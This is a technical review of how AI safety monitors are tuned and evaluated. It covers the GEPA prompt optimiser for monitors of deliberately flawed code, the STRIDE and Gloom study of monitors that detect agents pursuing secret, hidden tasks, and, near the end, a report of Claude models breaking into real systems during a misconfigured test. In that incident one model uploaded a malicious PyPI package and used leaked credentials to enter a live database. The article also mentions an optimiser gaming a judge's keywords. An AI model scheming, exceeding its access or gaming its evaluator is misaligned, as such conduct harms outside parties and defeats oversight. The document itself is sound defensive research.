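A severe failure can also look minor. Ghafouri's judges were good at spotting wrong doses but poor at spotting values the agent had misreported from a patient's file. Most of the judges missed 18 errors in the two most serious classes, all of them misreported values. In nine of 40 explanations Ghafouri read, the judge noted that the value contradicted the file but still called the record safe. A prompt that tells judges to give a fail only for clear, material failures could easily make this more common.

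The best reply is that the pool is a minimum requirement. A monitor that misses an obvious and severe failure is unfit for use, whatever else it can do, and the discarded student-safety prompt shows that the check can catch such a monitor before deployment. Random samples of real traffic are a poor substitute, since MagicSchool tried them and found too few true failures to measure anything. If one response in 10,000 were a critical failure, the team would have to label about 600,000 responses to collect 60.

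A team can also fix several of the weaknesses. It can hold back part of the pool until it has chosen its prompts, or write new cases afterwards. It can add real incidents as they occur, and it can build cases as Ghafouri did, by inserting a known error into a correct record. The severity of such a case depends on what the error would do to a patient, so the pool can include severe errors that look routine. Each faulty record also forms a matched pair with the correct original, as the samples in AutoMonitor-Bench do.

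## Optimising a monitor's prompt with GEPA for small audit budgets

MagicSchool's team rewrote most of its evaluators' prompts by hand. A prompt optimiser automates that work by repeatedly rewriting a model's instructions and keeping the versions that score best on a set of examples. For a monitor, the hard part is choosing the score, because most optimisers average a result over individual examples, while recall at a small audit budget depends on how the harmful outputs compare with the few harmless ones that look most suspicious.

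### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser whose name is short for Genetic-Pareto. It starts from a simple prompt and two sets of examples. It learns from the training set and uses the validation set only to compare prompts. It then repeats five steps until it has used up a fixed number of trial runs:

1. Pick one prompt from the pool of those kept so far.
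2. Run the model with that prompt on a few training examples. The default is three in DSPy, a software library for building programs out of language-model calls.
3. Show a second model, called the reflection model, the prompt, the first model's reasoning and answers, the scores, and written feedback on the errors.
4. Have the reflection model write a new prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If the score has not improved, discard the prompt. If it has, add the prompt to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

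At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

The "Pareto" part is the rule for picking a prompt in the first step. Suppose there are three validation examples. Prompt A gets the first two right, prompt B only the third, and prompt C only the first. GEPA drops C because A gets everything right that C does. It keeps B, which has a lower average than A but may contain an idea that A lacks. It then picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, in proportion to the number of examples each is best on. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best prompt so far.

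Written feedback matters because a score of zero alone doesn't show the reflection model what went wrong. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used GEPA on an agent that writes reports with citations. When they replaced feedback on each aspect of the citations with a single number, the optimised prompts did worse than the original on new topics.

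GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 across six tasks, including mathematics and multi-step question answering. Prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 9.0 points, so a tuned prompt may still help when a monitor's underlying model changes. But none of the six tasks measures recall at a low false alarm rate.

### Tuning a monitor on pairs of programs

In a one-week research sprint in late 2025, a small team used GEPA to tune a monitor that looks for deliberately flawed code. The monitor reads a programming problem and a solution, reasons in writing, and returns a suspicion score from 0 to 100. DSPy's *Tutorial* on the method uses GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, as the monitor and the much larger GPT-5 as the reflection model.

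The training data were 200 pairs, each with a correct and a flawed solution to the same problem. The monitor scored the two solutions separately. The reward was 1 if the flawed solution had the higher score and 0 otherwise, including for ties. The feedback included both scores and an input that exposed the flaw. If the order was wrong, it also included a request for more precise numbers at the low end of the scale.

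The team then tested the monitor on 169 problems with flawed solutions from a different dataset, where the flaws tend to be subtler. All the flawed programs in both datasets are constructed test cases.

DSPy's tutorial includes the log of one run, which took about 18 minutes. With the starting prompt, the monitor ordered 69 of 100 validation pairs correctly. In 14 of the 20 rounds, it ordered all three training pairs correctly, so GEPA didn't write a new prompt. The other six rounds each produced one. One of the six new prompts brought no improvement on its round's three training pairs. With each of the other five, the monitor ordered between 76 and 81 of the validation pairs correctly. GEPA returned one of the two prompts that reached 81.

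### Results at budgets from 0.5% to 5%

The team reported its results as "safety", which it defined as the chance that no flawed program gets through in a sequence of problems. DSPy's tutorial defines safety as recall at a given false alarm rate. The two definitions give the same value only if the sequence contains one flawed program. With a recall of 90% and independent errors, the chance of catching all ten flawed programs in a sequence is 35%, and a 90% chance would require a recall of about 99%. The tutorial's code calculates safety from a set of test programs and a budget, without a sequence length, so the figures are best read as recall.

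The team tried audit budgets from 0.5% to 5% of harmless programs, in steps of half a percentage point. At a 1% budget, the monitors with optimised prompts reached about 90%. The two baselines, standard monitors from AISI's ControlArena library, did not exceed 70%. One baseline uses a single score from the model, and the other averages ten scores.

The single-score baseline stayed at about 20% even as the budget grew. A larger budget normally allows a lower threshold, which catches more flawed programs, so the flat result suggests that many programs had the same score. Formatting errors contributed to this because the software recorded a score of 0 whenever it couldn't read the monitor's answer. A flawed program with a score of 0 won't be reviewed at any threshold the budget allows.

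The new monitor's stricter output format probably reduced these errors. Even with an untuned prompt, the new monitor gave flawed programs a wider spread of scores and beat both baselines at budgets above 4%. Part of the gap between the baselines and the optimised monitors therefore comes from the format. Comparing the new monitor before and after tuning is a fairer test of GEPA, and the team found that tuning brought the largest single improvement.

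The team also fine-tuned the optimised monitor, training the model's weights on its own answers for pairs it had ordered correctly. This made no significant difference at most budgets, but at a 0.5% budget the fine-tuned monitor reached 85%, while no other monitor exceeded 60%.

The results at the smallest budgets are based on very little data. If each of the 169 problems supplies one sound program, a 0.5% budget allows less than one false alarm and a 1% budget allows between one and two. The optimised prompt's jump from 60% or less to about 90% could therefore depend on a single sound program with an unusually high score. The five repeats of the test used the same problems, so they measure only the monitor's randomness. The minimum sample size rule in Neyman-Pearson classification requires at least 299 harmless outputs to be 95% sure that the false alarm rate stays within 1%.

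The size of the test is also in some doubt, because the chart caption in the tutorial gives 40 test programs instead of 169. For a recall of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about 84% to 94% with 169 flawed programs and about 77% to 96% with 40. Uncertainty about the threshold would widen both intervals.

The 90% figure is also hard to reconcile with the tutorial's log. If a monitor flags 90% of flawed programs and 1% of sound ones, then in at least 89% of pairs it flags only the flawed program and so orders the pair correctly. But with the best prompt in the log, the monitor ordered only 81% of pairs correctly, and those pairs were supposed to be easier. The team's published prompt came from a different run and may have been better, or the "subtler" flaws may have been no harder for this monitor to detect. Testing one prompt on both datasets would settle the question.

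### A good ranking with no recall

The average pairwise reward is similar to AUROC, the chance that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one. Neither is the same as recall at a 1% budget. Two hypothetical monitors with equal AUROCs show how far apart the two measures can be:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful outputs | 90% above every harmless output, 10% at the harmless median | All at the 95th percentile of harmless outputs |
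| AUROC | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recall at a 1% budget | 90% | 0% |
| Recall at a 6% budget | 90% | 100% |

Monitor B ranks every harmful output above 95% of the harmless ones but below the other 5%. A team that can review only 1% of harmless outputs will therefore use up its budget before it reaches any harmful ones. With a budget of 6%, B becomes the better monitor. The two monitors have the same AUROC, so an optimiser that maximises AUROC would not favour either.

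Another weakness of the pairwise reward is that it compares only solutions to the same problem. Suppose the monitor spreads its scores for sound solutions evenly between 0 and 90, with higher scores for problems that look more unusual, and scores each flawed solution five points above the sound solution to the same problem. Every pair is ordered correctly, so the average reward is a perfect 1. But a reviewer has to apply one threshold to all problems, and a flawed solution to an ordinary problem will score far below a sound solution to an unusual one. The AUROC is therefore only 0.55, and recall at a 1% budget is about 7%.

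Matched pairs in AutoMonitor-Bench keep a monitor from doing well just by reacting to the task. But if the reward depends only on the order within each pair, the monitor isn't penalised for how strongly the task affects its scores. The size of the gap doesn't affect the reward either, so scores of 6 and 5 earn the same reward as 90 and 0.

It would be difficult to reward recall at a 1% budget directly in GEPA, because this recall has to be measured on a large set of outputs, and GEPA accepts or rejects a new prompt after running it on about three examples. The score threshold for a 1% budget also changes with the prompt, so each new prompt would need new scores for several hundred harmless outputs.

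The team could use less compute by searching with the pairwise reward and using recall at the intended budget only to choose the final prompt. The run in the tutorial ended with six prompts in its pool, including the original. Scoring each of them on 1,000 harmless and 200 flawed programs would take 7,200 calls to a very small model. The team would then need new programs to estimate the chosen prompt's recall.

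### Tied scores

If 5% of harmless outputs share the top score, no threshold gives a 1% budget, because any threshold that flags anything flags at least 5% of harmless outputs. Suppose 60% of harmful outputs also have the top score. To stay within the 1% budget, reviewers have to pick a random fifth of the tied outputs, so recall is 12%. If the monitor ranked the harmful outputs above the harmless ones within the tied group, recall at the same budget would be 60%.

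Adding a small random number to each score breaks the ties, but this is equivalent to choosing at random among the tied outputs. Averaging several scores from the monitor can do better, because the extra scores may contain information about which outputs are worse. This may be why the ten-score baseline beat the single-score one, especially at small budgets. The ten-score baseline also needs ten times as many calls.

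The reward used in tuning can itself cause ties. The team first tried absolute error, with a target score of 100 for flawed programs and 0 for sound ones, and the monitor's scores clustered at 0 and 100. This is what one would expect. If a program has a 30% chance of being flawed, a score of 30 has an expected error of

0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42

while a score of 0 has an expected error of only 0.3 × 100 = 30. Under absolute error, the best score is 0 whenever the chance of a flaw is below one half and 100 whenever it is above. A monitor that follows this incentive throws away the difference between a 5% chance and a 45% chance, which is exactly what a reviewer with a small budget needs.

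The team then tried squared error, which penalises large errors more heavily. In theory this should have worked, because reporting the true chance of a flaw minimises the expected squared error. For the same program, a score of 30 has an expected squared error of 2,100, compared with 3,000 for a score of 0. The scores still clustered, perhaps because the model was too confident or because of how the feedback was worded. The team switched to the pairwise reward, which gives nothing for ties, and the scores spread out.

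It is still unclear which reward is best. A reader reran the team's code with GPT-4.1 nano and a scale of 0 to 10, and found that squared error best separated sound programs from flawed ones. The reader suspected that the team's feedback text had caused the earlier trouble. The reader also pointed out that the team's monitor used only about ten different values on its scale of 0 to 100, which left many ties even with the pairwise reward.

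### Signs of overfitting

An optimised prompt is overfitted if it improves results on the examples used for tuning but not on new ones. One sign would be text that applies only to particular training examples. In the log from DSPy's tutorial, the first rewrite added notes on three programming problems, with reminders of what an honest solution to each looks like. Later rewrites added notes on more problems. The prompt that GEPA returned still has notes on three of these problems, and its general rules include a detail from one training program.

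The team's own final prompt also has a section of examples. The team considered whether this was overfitting and concluded that it wasn't, because the examples did not appear to be specific to particular problems. That reading seems generous, since one example names its problem and another describes a recognisable task.

The test on a different dataset is better evidence, because the monitor could not have done well there by memorising the training flaws. Both datasets use problems from the same large collection, and the tutorial's code does not remove problems that appear in both. But any overlap could help very little, because the prompt has notes on only three problems.

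Problem-specific notes may do no harm. In the experiment by Lumer and colleagues, nearly half the words in the winning prompt were memorised answers to training questions. These answers earned no extra reward, even on the questions they came from. The prompt still raised the agent's average reward on 500 tasks about new topics from 0.702 to 0.781.

That gain of 0.079 was much smaller than the rise on the validation set, from 0.672 to 0.874. Lumer and colleagues attribute the difference to choosing the best of several prompts on only 24 tasks with a noisy judge, which favours lucky prompts. So a prompt can have an inflated validation score even if it contains no memorised examples, and a team can't detect the inflation by reading the prompt.

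Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rough formula for the gain one would expect from luck alone, when none of the new prompts is really better than the original:

expected gain from luck ≈ (standard deviation of the change per example / √number of examples) × √(2 × ln(number of prompts tried))

The tutorial's log contains enough detail to apply the formula. Compared with the starting prompt, the returned prompt corrected the order of 17 validation pairs and got 5 wrong that had been right, a net gain of 12 points. The standard deviation of the change per pair is about 0.45. With 100 pairs and five new prompts, the formula gives about 8 points. It tends to overestimate, as Giummarra and colleagues found when they simulated the same process. Part of the 12-point gain is therefore probably real, but the true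 improvement is likely to be smaller.

A gain on validation data may not carry over to new data. SkillOpt, an optimiser similar to GEPA, raised one model's score on a question-answering task from 0.620 to 0.776 on the data used for selection, but the score on new questions fell by 3.2 points. GEPA's improvement on mathematics problems did carry over, with the share of correct answers to new problems rising from 82.8% to 90.4%.

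Very small training sets seem especially risky. In *MAGE* (2026), which used only 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. The monitoring team had 200 pairs, and DSPy warns that GEPA will overfit without a separate validation set. But neither more data nor a validation set guarantees that a prompt will work on new data. A controlled test has to compare a prompt's scores on familiar and unfamiliar material as tuning continues, as the later experiments with the STRIDE and Gloom datasets do.

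A team can also delete the suspicious text and measure how the monitor's performance changes. The reader who reran the code cut all the examples and the most specific descriptions of flaws from an optimised prompt, and AUROC fell by about 0.03. The reader considered this small drop acceptable in exchange for a lower risk of overfitting.

The effect of the cut may not be small at a 1% budget, because the same fall in AUROC can come with very different falls in recall. If the cut moved 3% of flawed programs from above every sound program to below all of them, AUROC would fall by 0.03 and recall by three percentage points. If it moved 60% of flawed programs from above every sound program to the 95th percentile of sound programs, AUROC would also fall by 0.03, but recall at a 1% budget would fall by 60 points. Repeating the deletion test and measuring recall at the intended budget would show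 which had happened.

Even a prompt that works well on new data can't make up for a weak model. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests monitors that look for false citations, used GEPA to tune the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The tuned prompt helped, but the larger Claude Opus 4.7 caught far more false citations (90%) with the untuned prompt, at a similar false alarm rate.

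## STRIDE and Gloom: when further prompt optimisation stops helping

The GEPA sprint tuned and tested its monitor on short programs, so it could not show whether a tuned prompt also works on agents that carry out long tasks. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf et al., 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, tuning monitors on 2,000 synthetic transcripts written by language models and testing them on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software environments. Choosing the best of 15 ready-made prompts did about as well as most of the more elaborate tuning that followed.

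The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its monitors are meant to detect scheming, in which an agent pursues a goal that conflicts with its task and deliberately hides this from the people overseeing it. They are black-box monitors, which receive the agent's actions and the results but not its chain of thought.

### Invented transcripts for tuning, executable checks for testing

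STRIDE and Gloom are two programs that generate transcripts for tuning. In STRIDE, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a whole transcript, including the results of the agent's commands. Claude Sonnet 4 then rates its realism from 1 to 10, and Gemini revises anything below 7, up to 15 times. In an early version, Claude flagged the harmful behaviour as unrealistic and Gemini removed it, so the researchers had to tell both models to leave that behaviour alone.

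In Gloom, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as the agent and another simulates the computer it works on. Harmless agents can be told to be clumsy or make mistakes, so that the monitor has to tell accidents from deliberate harm. In both STRIDE and Gloom, another model checks each transcript against what the agent was supposed to do, and the researchers discard those that don't match. They took 1,000 transcripts from each.

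The test transcripts come from ControlArena, the AISI library that also supplied the baselines in the GEPA sprint. There are 1,500 from each of five environments:

- AgentDojo, with office tasks such as email and banking
- BashBench, a Linux command line
- a set of cloud configuration tasks
- RogueEval, in which the agent can edit code that runs or evaluates AI models
- SHADE-Arena, with longer office tasks

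The agents were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the harmful half, the agent had a secret second task, and a program checked whether the agent had completed that task, for instance by looking for a changed record.

Testing on ControlArena is stricter than testing on invented transcripts held back from optimisation. A prompt gains nothing there from having picked up quirks of STRIDE's writing, and because a program assigns the labels, a monitor can't do well by sharing a judge model's habits. The harmful runs are still constructed test cases, since the agents were following instructions.

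### Average recall over budgets from 0% to 20%

Storf and colleagues measured performance by partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve between false alarm rates of 0% and 20%, divided by 0.2. This is the average recall over all audit budgets in that range. A perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor that scores transcripts at random catches 0% of harmful ones at a budget of 0% and 20% at a budget of 20%, so its average recall is 0.1.

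The same number can be calculated one harmful transcript at a time. Leaving ties aside, it is the average over harmful transcripts of

max(0, 1 − (share of harmless transcripts that score higher) / 0.2)

A harmful transcript that outscores every harmless one contributes 1, and a transcript that 20% or more of the harmless ones outscore contributes nothing.

Partial AUROC separates the two hypothetical monitors that tied on AUROC at 0.95. The monitor that put 90% of harmful outputs above every harmless output has a partial AUROC of 0.90, while the one that put all harmful outputs at the 95th percentile has 0.75. But 0.75 overstates the performance of a monitor that finds no harmful outputs at a 1% budget.

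Budgets up to 1% make up only a twentieth of the range scored. A monitor that caught nothing at those budgets and everything at higher ones would still score 0.95. One of the study's main results, a score of 0.866, is compatible with any recall from zero to about 91% at a 1% budget. At the top of the range, a developer with 100,000 outputs a day would review almost 20,000 harmless ones.

Storf and colleagues chose 20% as a practical cut-off to exclude false alarm rates nobody would accept. They also considered log-AUROC, which gives more weight to very low false alarm rates, but found it noisy and sensitive to one of its settings. Another option is recall at a single strict false alarm budget. With 3,750 harmless test transcripts, a 1% budget allows 37 false alarms, which is enough for a reasonable estimate.

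The format of the monitor's answer mattered more than any later tuning. In a preliminary comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a partial AUROC of about 0.27 when it answered yes or no, and 0.495 with an average of five such answers. It reached 0.905 when it gave one score from 1 to 10, which leaves room to raise the threshold.

### Choosing one of 15 prompts

The researchers wrote three simple prompts and asked six frontier models to write two each. They then tried all 15 prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the monitor, which makes 45 combinations, and kept the best on each set of invented transcripts.

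| Monitor | Tuned on | Test partial AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt | Nothing | 0.735 |
| Best of 45 combinations | Gloom | 0.853 |
| Best of 45 combinations | STRIDE | 0.866 |
| One-sentence prompt, refined by people | Gloom | 0.895 |
| Selection and one round of refinement | 1,000 ControlArena transcripts | 0.81 |

Both selected monitors clearly beat the one-sentence prompt, so invented transcripts are good enough to tell a strong prompt from a weak one. Smaller differences between prompts carry over to the test less reliably. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the worst, middle and best prompts on STRIDE ranked in the same order on the test. The best prompt on Gloom did slightly worse on the test than the middle one, although the difference was within the margin of error.

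### Refinement by people and by programs

Next, the researchers tried to improve on selection through human refinement. They grouped a monitor's errors by theme, found other monitors that had judged those transcripts correctly, and searched those monitors' reasoning for the idea that had led to the correct judgement. They wrote five versions of the prompt that included this idea, from a gentle hint to a strict rule, and kept the version with the best partial AUROC on validation data. They stopped after three rounds because each fix had begun to cause new errors elsewhere.

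They also used two prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites a prompt after a second model has studied its errors. MIPROv2 drafts instructions and worked examples, then uses a statistical model of past results to decide which combinations to try next. Both ran on their smallest standard budget, from three starting points: the one-sentence prompt, the best selected prompt and the best human-refined prompt.

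Tuning the one-sentence prompt produced real gains on the test, but tuning a prompt that had already won the selection mostly produced none and made some results worse. The only statistically significant improvement over selection was human refinement on STRIDE, one of six comparisons (three methods on two datasets). Even if no method had any real effect, six independent comparisons would have about a 14% chance of showing at least one apparent improvement at the usual 95% level.

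Storf and colleagues describe the failures as overfitting, but the evidence is mixed. According to a figure caption, human refinement on Gloom improved performance on the tuning data but not on the test data, which fits the definition of overfitting. According to the main text, performance on the tuning data didn't improve significantly either. In that case, the tuning had stopped working but had not fitted the prompt to misleading patterns in the data.

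The highest test score, 0.895, also doesn't fit well with the idea of a plateau. It came from the prompt that people refined on Gloom, starting from the one-sentence version, and it is about 0.04 above the score of the monitor selected on the same data. Part of that lead may be luck, because the researchers single out this prompt for its test score, and the best of many test scores tends to be too high. Even so, the result suggests that a careful person may do better by refining a plain prompt than by patching a long one that is already good.

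### A reward that ignores the order of scores

GEPA and MIPROv2 need a reward for each example, but partial AUROC is computed over a whole dataset. The researchers therefore rewarded the optimisers for correct classification, treating a suspicion score of 5 as the boundary between harmless and harmful. This reward is the same for a harmful transcript scored 7 as for one scored 10.

Two hypothetical monitors show what this can hide. Both give a score of 2 to 90% of harmless transcripts and a score of 3 to 10% of harmful ones.

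| | Monitor P | Monitor Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the other 90% of harmful transcripts | 9 | 7 |
| Score of the other 10% of harmless transcripts | 7 | 9 |
| Correct classifications | 90% | 90% |
| Partial AUROC | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Recall at a 1% budget | 90% | 0% |

This reward does not favour P. The pairwise reward from the GEPA sprint would do better, because it depends on which transcript scores higher.

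Storf and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but doubt that it explains the plateau, because selection and human refinement used partial AUROC directly and levelled off at a similar point. That argument is fair for the study as a whole but weaker for GEPA and MIPROv2, which did not optimise partial AUROC. The one significant gain and the highest test score both came from human refinement, the only heavier method that used partial AUROC to choose between prompts.

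The mismatch could also be avoided in principle, because the formula above gives each harmful transcript its own reward, and the average of those rewards is the partial AUROC. But this would take a lot of compute, since the monitor would have to score a large set of harmless transcripts again for each new prompt. Recall at a 1% budget has the same problem.

### The pilot on an open model

In a smaller experiment, the researchers compared prompt tuning with fine-tuning. They used the open model Kimi K2.6 because the companies that offer fine-tuning of their frontier models rejected training data about scheming. Selecting from the 15 prompts raised partial AUROC by 0.19 over the untuned baseline, to about 0.91. Human refinement, GEPA and fine-tuning did not significantly improve it further.

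The overall scores conceal large differences between environments:

| Environment | Untuned | Selected | Human-refined | GEPA | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BashBench | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| AgentDojo | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.949 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| RogueEval | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.737 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.826 |

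In the first three environments, the selected prompt is already close to perfect, so further tuning can gain little, but the other two leave plenty of room for improvement. Storf and colleagues call the tuned monitors essentially tied in each environment, except for differences of a few per cent in the noisier ones, but scores on RogueEval range from 0.655 to 0.788. GEPA is the worst of the four methods there and the best on SHADE-Arena, while human refinement is the best on RogueEval and the worst on SHADE-Arena. Tuning therefore changed what the monitors caught, but the gains and losses cancelled out in the total. A developer mainly worried about agents tampering with evaluation code would not regard these four monitors as equivalent.

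The SHADE-Arena figures are probably too high. The pilot left out 45% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts because they were too long for its set-up, and long transcripts are likely to be harder to judge.

### Competing explanations for the plateau

The invented transcripts may be too narrow, or too unlike real ones, to teach a monitor finer distinctions. The researchers tested this by tuning a monitor on 1,000 ControlArena transcripts kept out of the test set. If unrealistic data were the whole problem, this monitor should have done clearly better than those tuned on invented transcripts. It scored 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.83).

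Storf and colleagues call that comparable to their other monitors, but the entire interval lies below 0.853 and 0.866. The result is strange, because selection on data that resembles the test should do at least as well as selection on invented data. The most likely reason is that the 1,000 transcripts covered only some of the settings in the test. If so, this experiment also used tuning data that was too narrow, and it can't rule out narrow data as the explanation. The Kimi pilot doesn't rule it out either. It combined STRIDE and Gloom and still reached a plateau, but language models wrote the transcripts in both, so the two sets may lack the same things.

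Prompting itself could instead be the limit. An instruction such as "be more suspicious of deleted files" affects the monitor's judgement of every transcript, including those it used to get right. Fine-tuning can make more local changes, but it did not beat selection in the pilot, which is evidence against this explanation.

That evidence is weak, however, because the fine-tuning was light. Every training transcript had a target score of 1 or 10, so the model saw no examples of intermediate scores. When the researchers trained more aggressively, about 87% of the model's scores on validation data became 1 or 10, and its ability to rank transcripts collapsed. They therefore chose the gentlest setting that still helped, which gave its best validation result after 20 steps of 32 transcripts each. They regard the outcome as a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve.

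A third explanation is that actions alone don't contain enough evidence. Neither the pilot nor the 0.81 result tests this, since every monitor in both saw only actions. In a separate comparison, seeing the agent's chain of thought helped when the agent had mentioned the secret task there but left no trace of it in its actions. Any such limit depends on the kind of work the agent is doing, since scores were near-perfect in three of the environments.

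Tuning may also never have changed the monitor's procedure enough. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar plateau in a medical task where a language model judge must notice when a clinical note omits something the patient or doctor said. New wording, repeated votes and most optimisation with GEPA changed how often the judges flagged notes but did not make them usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. With false alarms limited to 10%, the best of eight simple designs reached 8.3% recall at a 6.5% false alarm rate.

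One prompt that GEPA produced instead told the judge to list the facts in the conversation and check each one against the note. When the model had little room to reason, this prompt also did hardly better than chance. When Fox and colleagues let it reason at greater length, it caught 36.9% of the incomplete notes with a 6.2% false alarm rate. They set the flagging rule for this prompt after seeing the results, so the exact figures may be optimistic, but the gap is large. A plateau found with one optimisation procedure and one reasoning allowance may therefore not hold with others. Storf and colleagues also ran most of their tests on monitors that date from 2025.

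### What the balanced test set leaves out

Half the test transcripts are harmful, so the scores are a poor guide to workload in deployment. This proportion doesn't distort partial AUROC, which, like AUROC, doesn't depend on the base rate.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers excluded runs in which an agent had a secret task but did not complete it, which were about 49% of the runs with a secret task. They had a sound reason, because an agent that ignored its instruction and one that tried and failed can leave the environment in the same state, so checking the environment doesn't show which transcripts are harmful.

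In deployment, though, a failed attempt is a warning a developer would want. If 51 of 100 runs with a secret task succeed and 20 are genuine attempts that fail, a monitor that catches 85% of the successes and 60% of the failures has 78% recall over all attempts. If it instead catches 95% of the failures, because failed attempts are often clumsy, its recall is 88%, and the test can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

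The exclusion matters even more for a blocking monitor, which has to act before the harm is complete. The test transcripts show the whole run, including the finished secret task, so a monitor could score well on them and still detect the problem too late to stop it.

The test also doesn't measure severity. The study's definition of scheming covers only egregious cases, and every completed secret task counts the same. A prompt could become better at catching altered calendar entries and worse at catching stolen data with no change in its score.

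### Safeguards with evidence and safeguards without

Developers can detect overfitting during prompt optimisation and avoid most of it by stopping early, at least for monitors like these. But nobody has yet shown that a tuned prompt can stay reliable at a 1% review budget or on the most severe failures.

Storf and colleagues provide evidence for using a test set from a different source. Theirs showed that some apparent improvements on invented transcripts did not carry over. Such a test detects overfitting but does not prevent it, and it becomes less reliable each time someone uses it to choose a prompt. Fox and colleagues guarded against this by fixing a held-out subset before their main search began and never showing it to an optimiser.

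The other safeguard is to stop after selecting a prompt. The researchers recommend collecting varied prompts from several models and from human experts, scoring them on invented transcripts, and deploying the winner. Scoring 45 combinations on 1,000 transcripts takes 45,000 monitor calls. Their results support this approach as a default for teams that have a good pool of prompts and care about average performance across settings. It should not be treated as a rule, given the refined prompt that scored 0.895 and the differences on RogueEval.

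Other safeguards are plausible, but the study did not test them. One is a fixed limit on false alarms during the search. Another is a pool of severe cases that the optimiser never sees. The team would run only the final prompt on this pool and reject the prompt if it missed any case. MagicSchool has a similar pool of egregious failures, but its team looked at them while revising prompts.

The third is for a person to read the final prompt before deployment. They can notice instructions that are too narrow, though not whether a validation score was lucky. For example, Storf and colleagues print one of the prompts that GEPA produced, which gives separate advice for content moderation, resource allocation, network security and recruitment. The prompt looks more like a list of the training scenarios than a general account of scheming.

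Reading is especially useful when a language model supplies the reward. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that exploited its judge's sensitivity to particular keywords. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the outputs imitated the phrasing the judge favoured, and the score alone could not distinguish this from real progress. In the STRIDE and Gloom experiments, the reward came from fixed labels, so the optimiser had no judge to exploit. It could still exploit accidental features of the invented transcripts, and the researchers report signs that it did.

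### Prompt search under a fixed error limit

No published study from 2026 appears to have optimised a safety monitor's prompt under a fixed limit on false alarms, though several come close. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) states the right goal, the highest recall within a false alarm budget, but applies it to setting thresholds for activation probes. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) uses GEPA to tune prompts that screen research papers, and gives partial credit for a false positive.

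Partial credit penalises one kind of error less than the other, but it doesn't limit the rate of either, so the false alarm rate depends on what the optimiser happens to find. The scores also become hard to interpret. When the credit for a false positive rose from 0.2 to 0.6, one baseline's score rose from 0.818 to 0.877, although none of its verdicts changed.

Jawad and colleagues solve the reverse problem for blocking monitors that return only a verdict. They limit the miss rate and look for the prompt that lets the most harmless inputs through. In the simpler of their two methods, GEPA produces 20 prompts from training data. The team then tests them on separate examples, discards any whose miss rate might exceed the limit, and keeps the remaining prompt with the fewest false alarms.

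This fails if none of the 20 prompts is good enough, as happened in four of 12 settings. The other method therefore keeps searching, rewriting acceptable prompts to reduce their false alarms and unacceptable ones to reduce their misses. It checks each new prompt against the same reserved examples, which would normally make the checks unreliable because the search could overfit to those examples. To prevent this, a statistical procedure gives the search only coarse information about how each prompt did. This method found an acceptable prompt in all 12 settings. Across 50 random splits of one dataset, at two different limits, every prompt it accepted stayed within its limit on new data.

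A similar procedure might let a team consult a hidden pool of severe cases more than once. The guarantee holds only if future inputs resemble the reserved examples, and it gives no protection against someone who keeps trying until an attack gets through.

The false alarm rates in these experiments are far too high for most review queues. When GPT-4o-mini monitored documents that may contain hidden instructions, a 10% limit on misses led to a prompt that blocked 42% of harmless documents, and a 30% limit led to one that blocked 14%.

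Swapping the roles of the two errors would give the method that a team with a small audit budget needs. Part of the problem would also become easier, because the limit would apply to false alarms on harmless outputs, which are plentiful. A 1% limit would require at least 299 harmless outputs to test one prompt, or 677 to test all 45 combinations in the STRIDE and Gloom selection. A monitor that gives scores can also meet the limit by raising its threshold, so the search would be more likely to find an acceptable option.

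Recall would then be harder to compare, because it is measured only on harmful examples. With 200 harmful transcripts and a recall of around 80%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points, which is larger than many of the gains an optimiser might find.

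## Tests on real incidents: Anthropic's retrospective check and Claude Code's auto mode

The harmful transcripts in the STRIDE and Gloom experiments came from agents following instructions to do harm. Real failures are rarer, but some leave a complete record, and a developer can run its monitors on that record to see what they would have flagged. Anthropic did this in September 2026 in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It has also published error rates for auto mode, a blocking monitor in its coding tool Claude Code, including the miss rate on real actions that went beyond what users wanted.

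### An attack during a misconfigured test

Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company. In each test, a model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

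In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for threats. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used these to enter a live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

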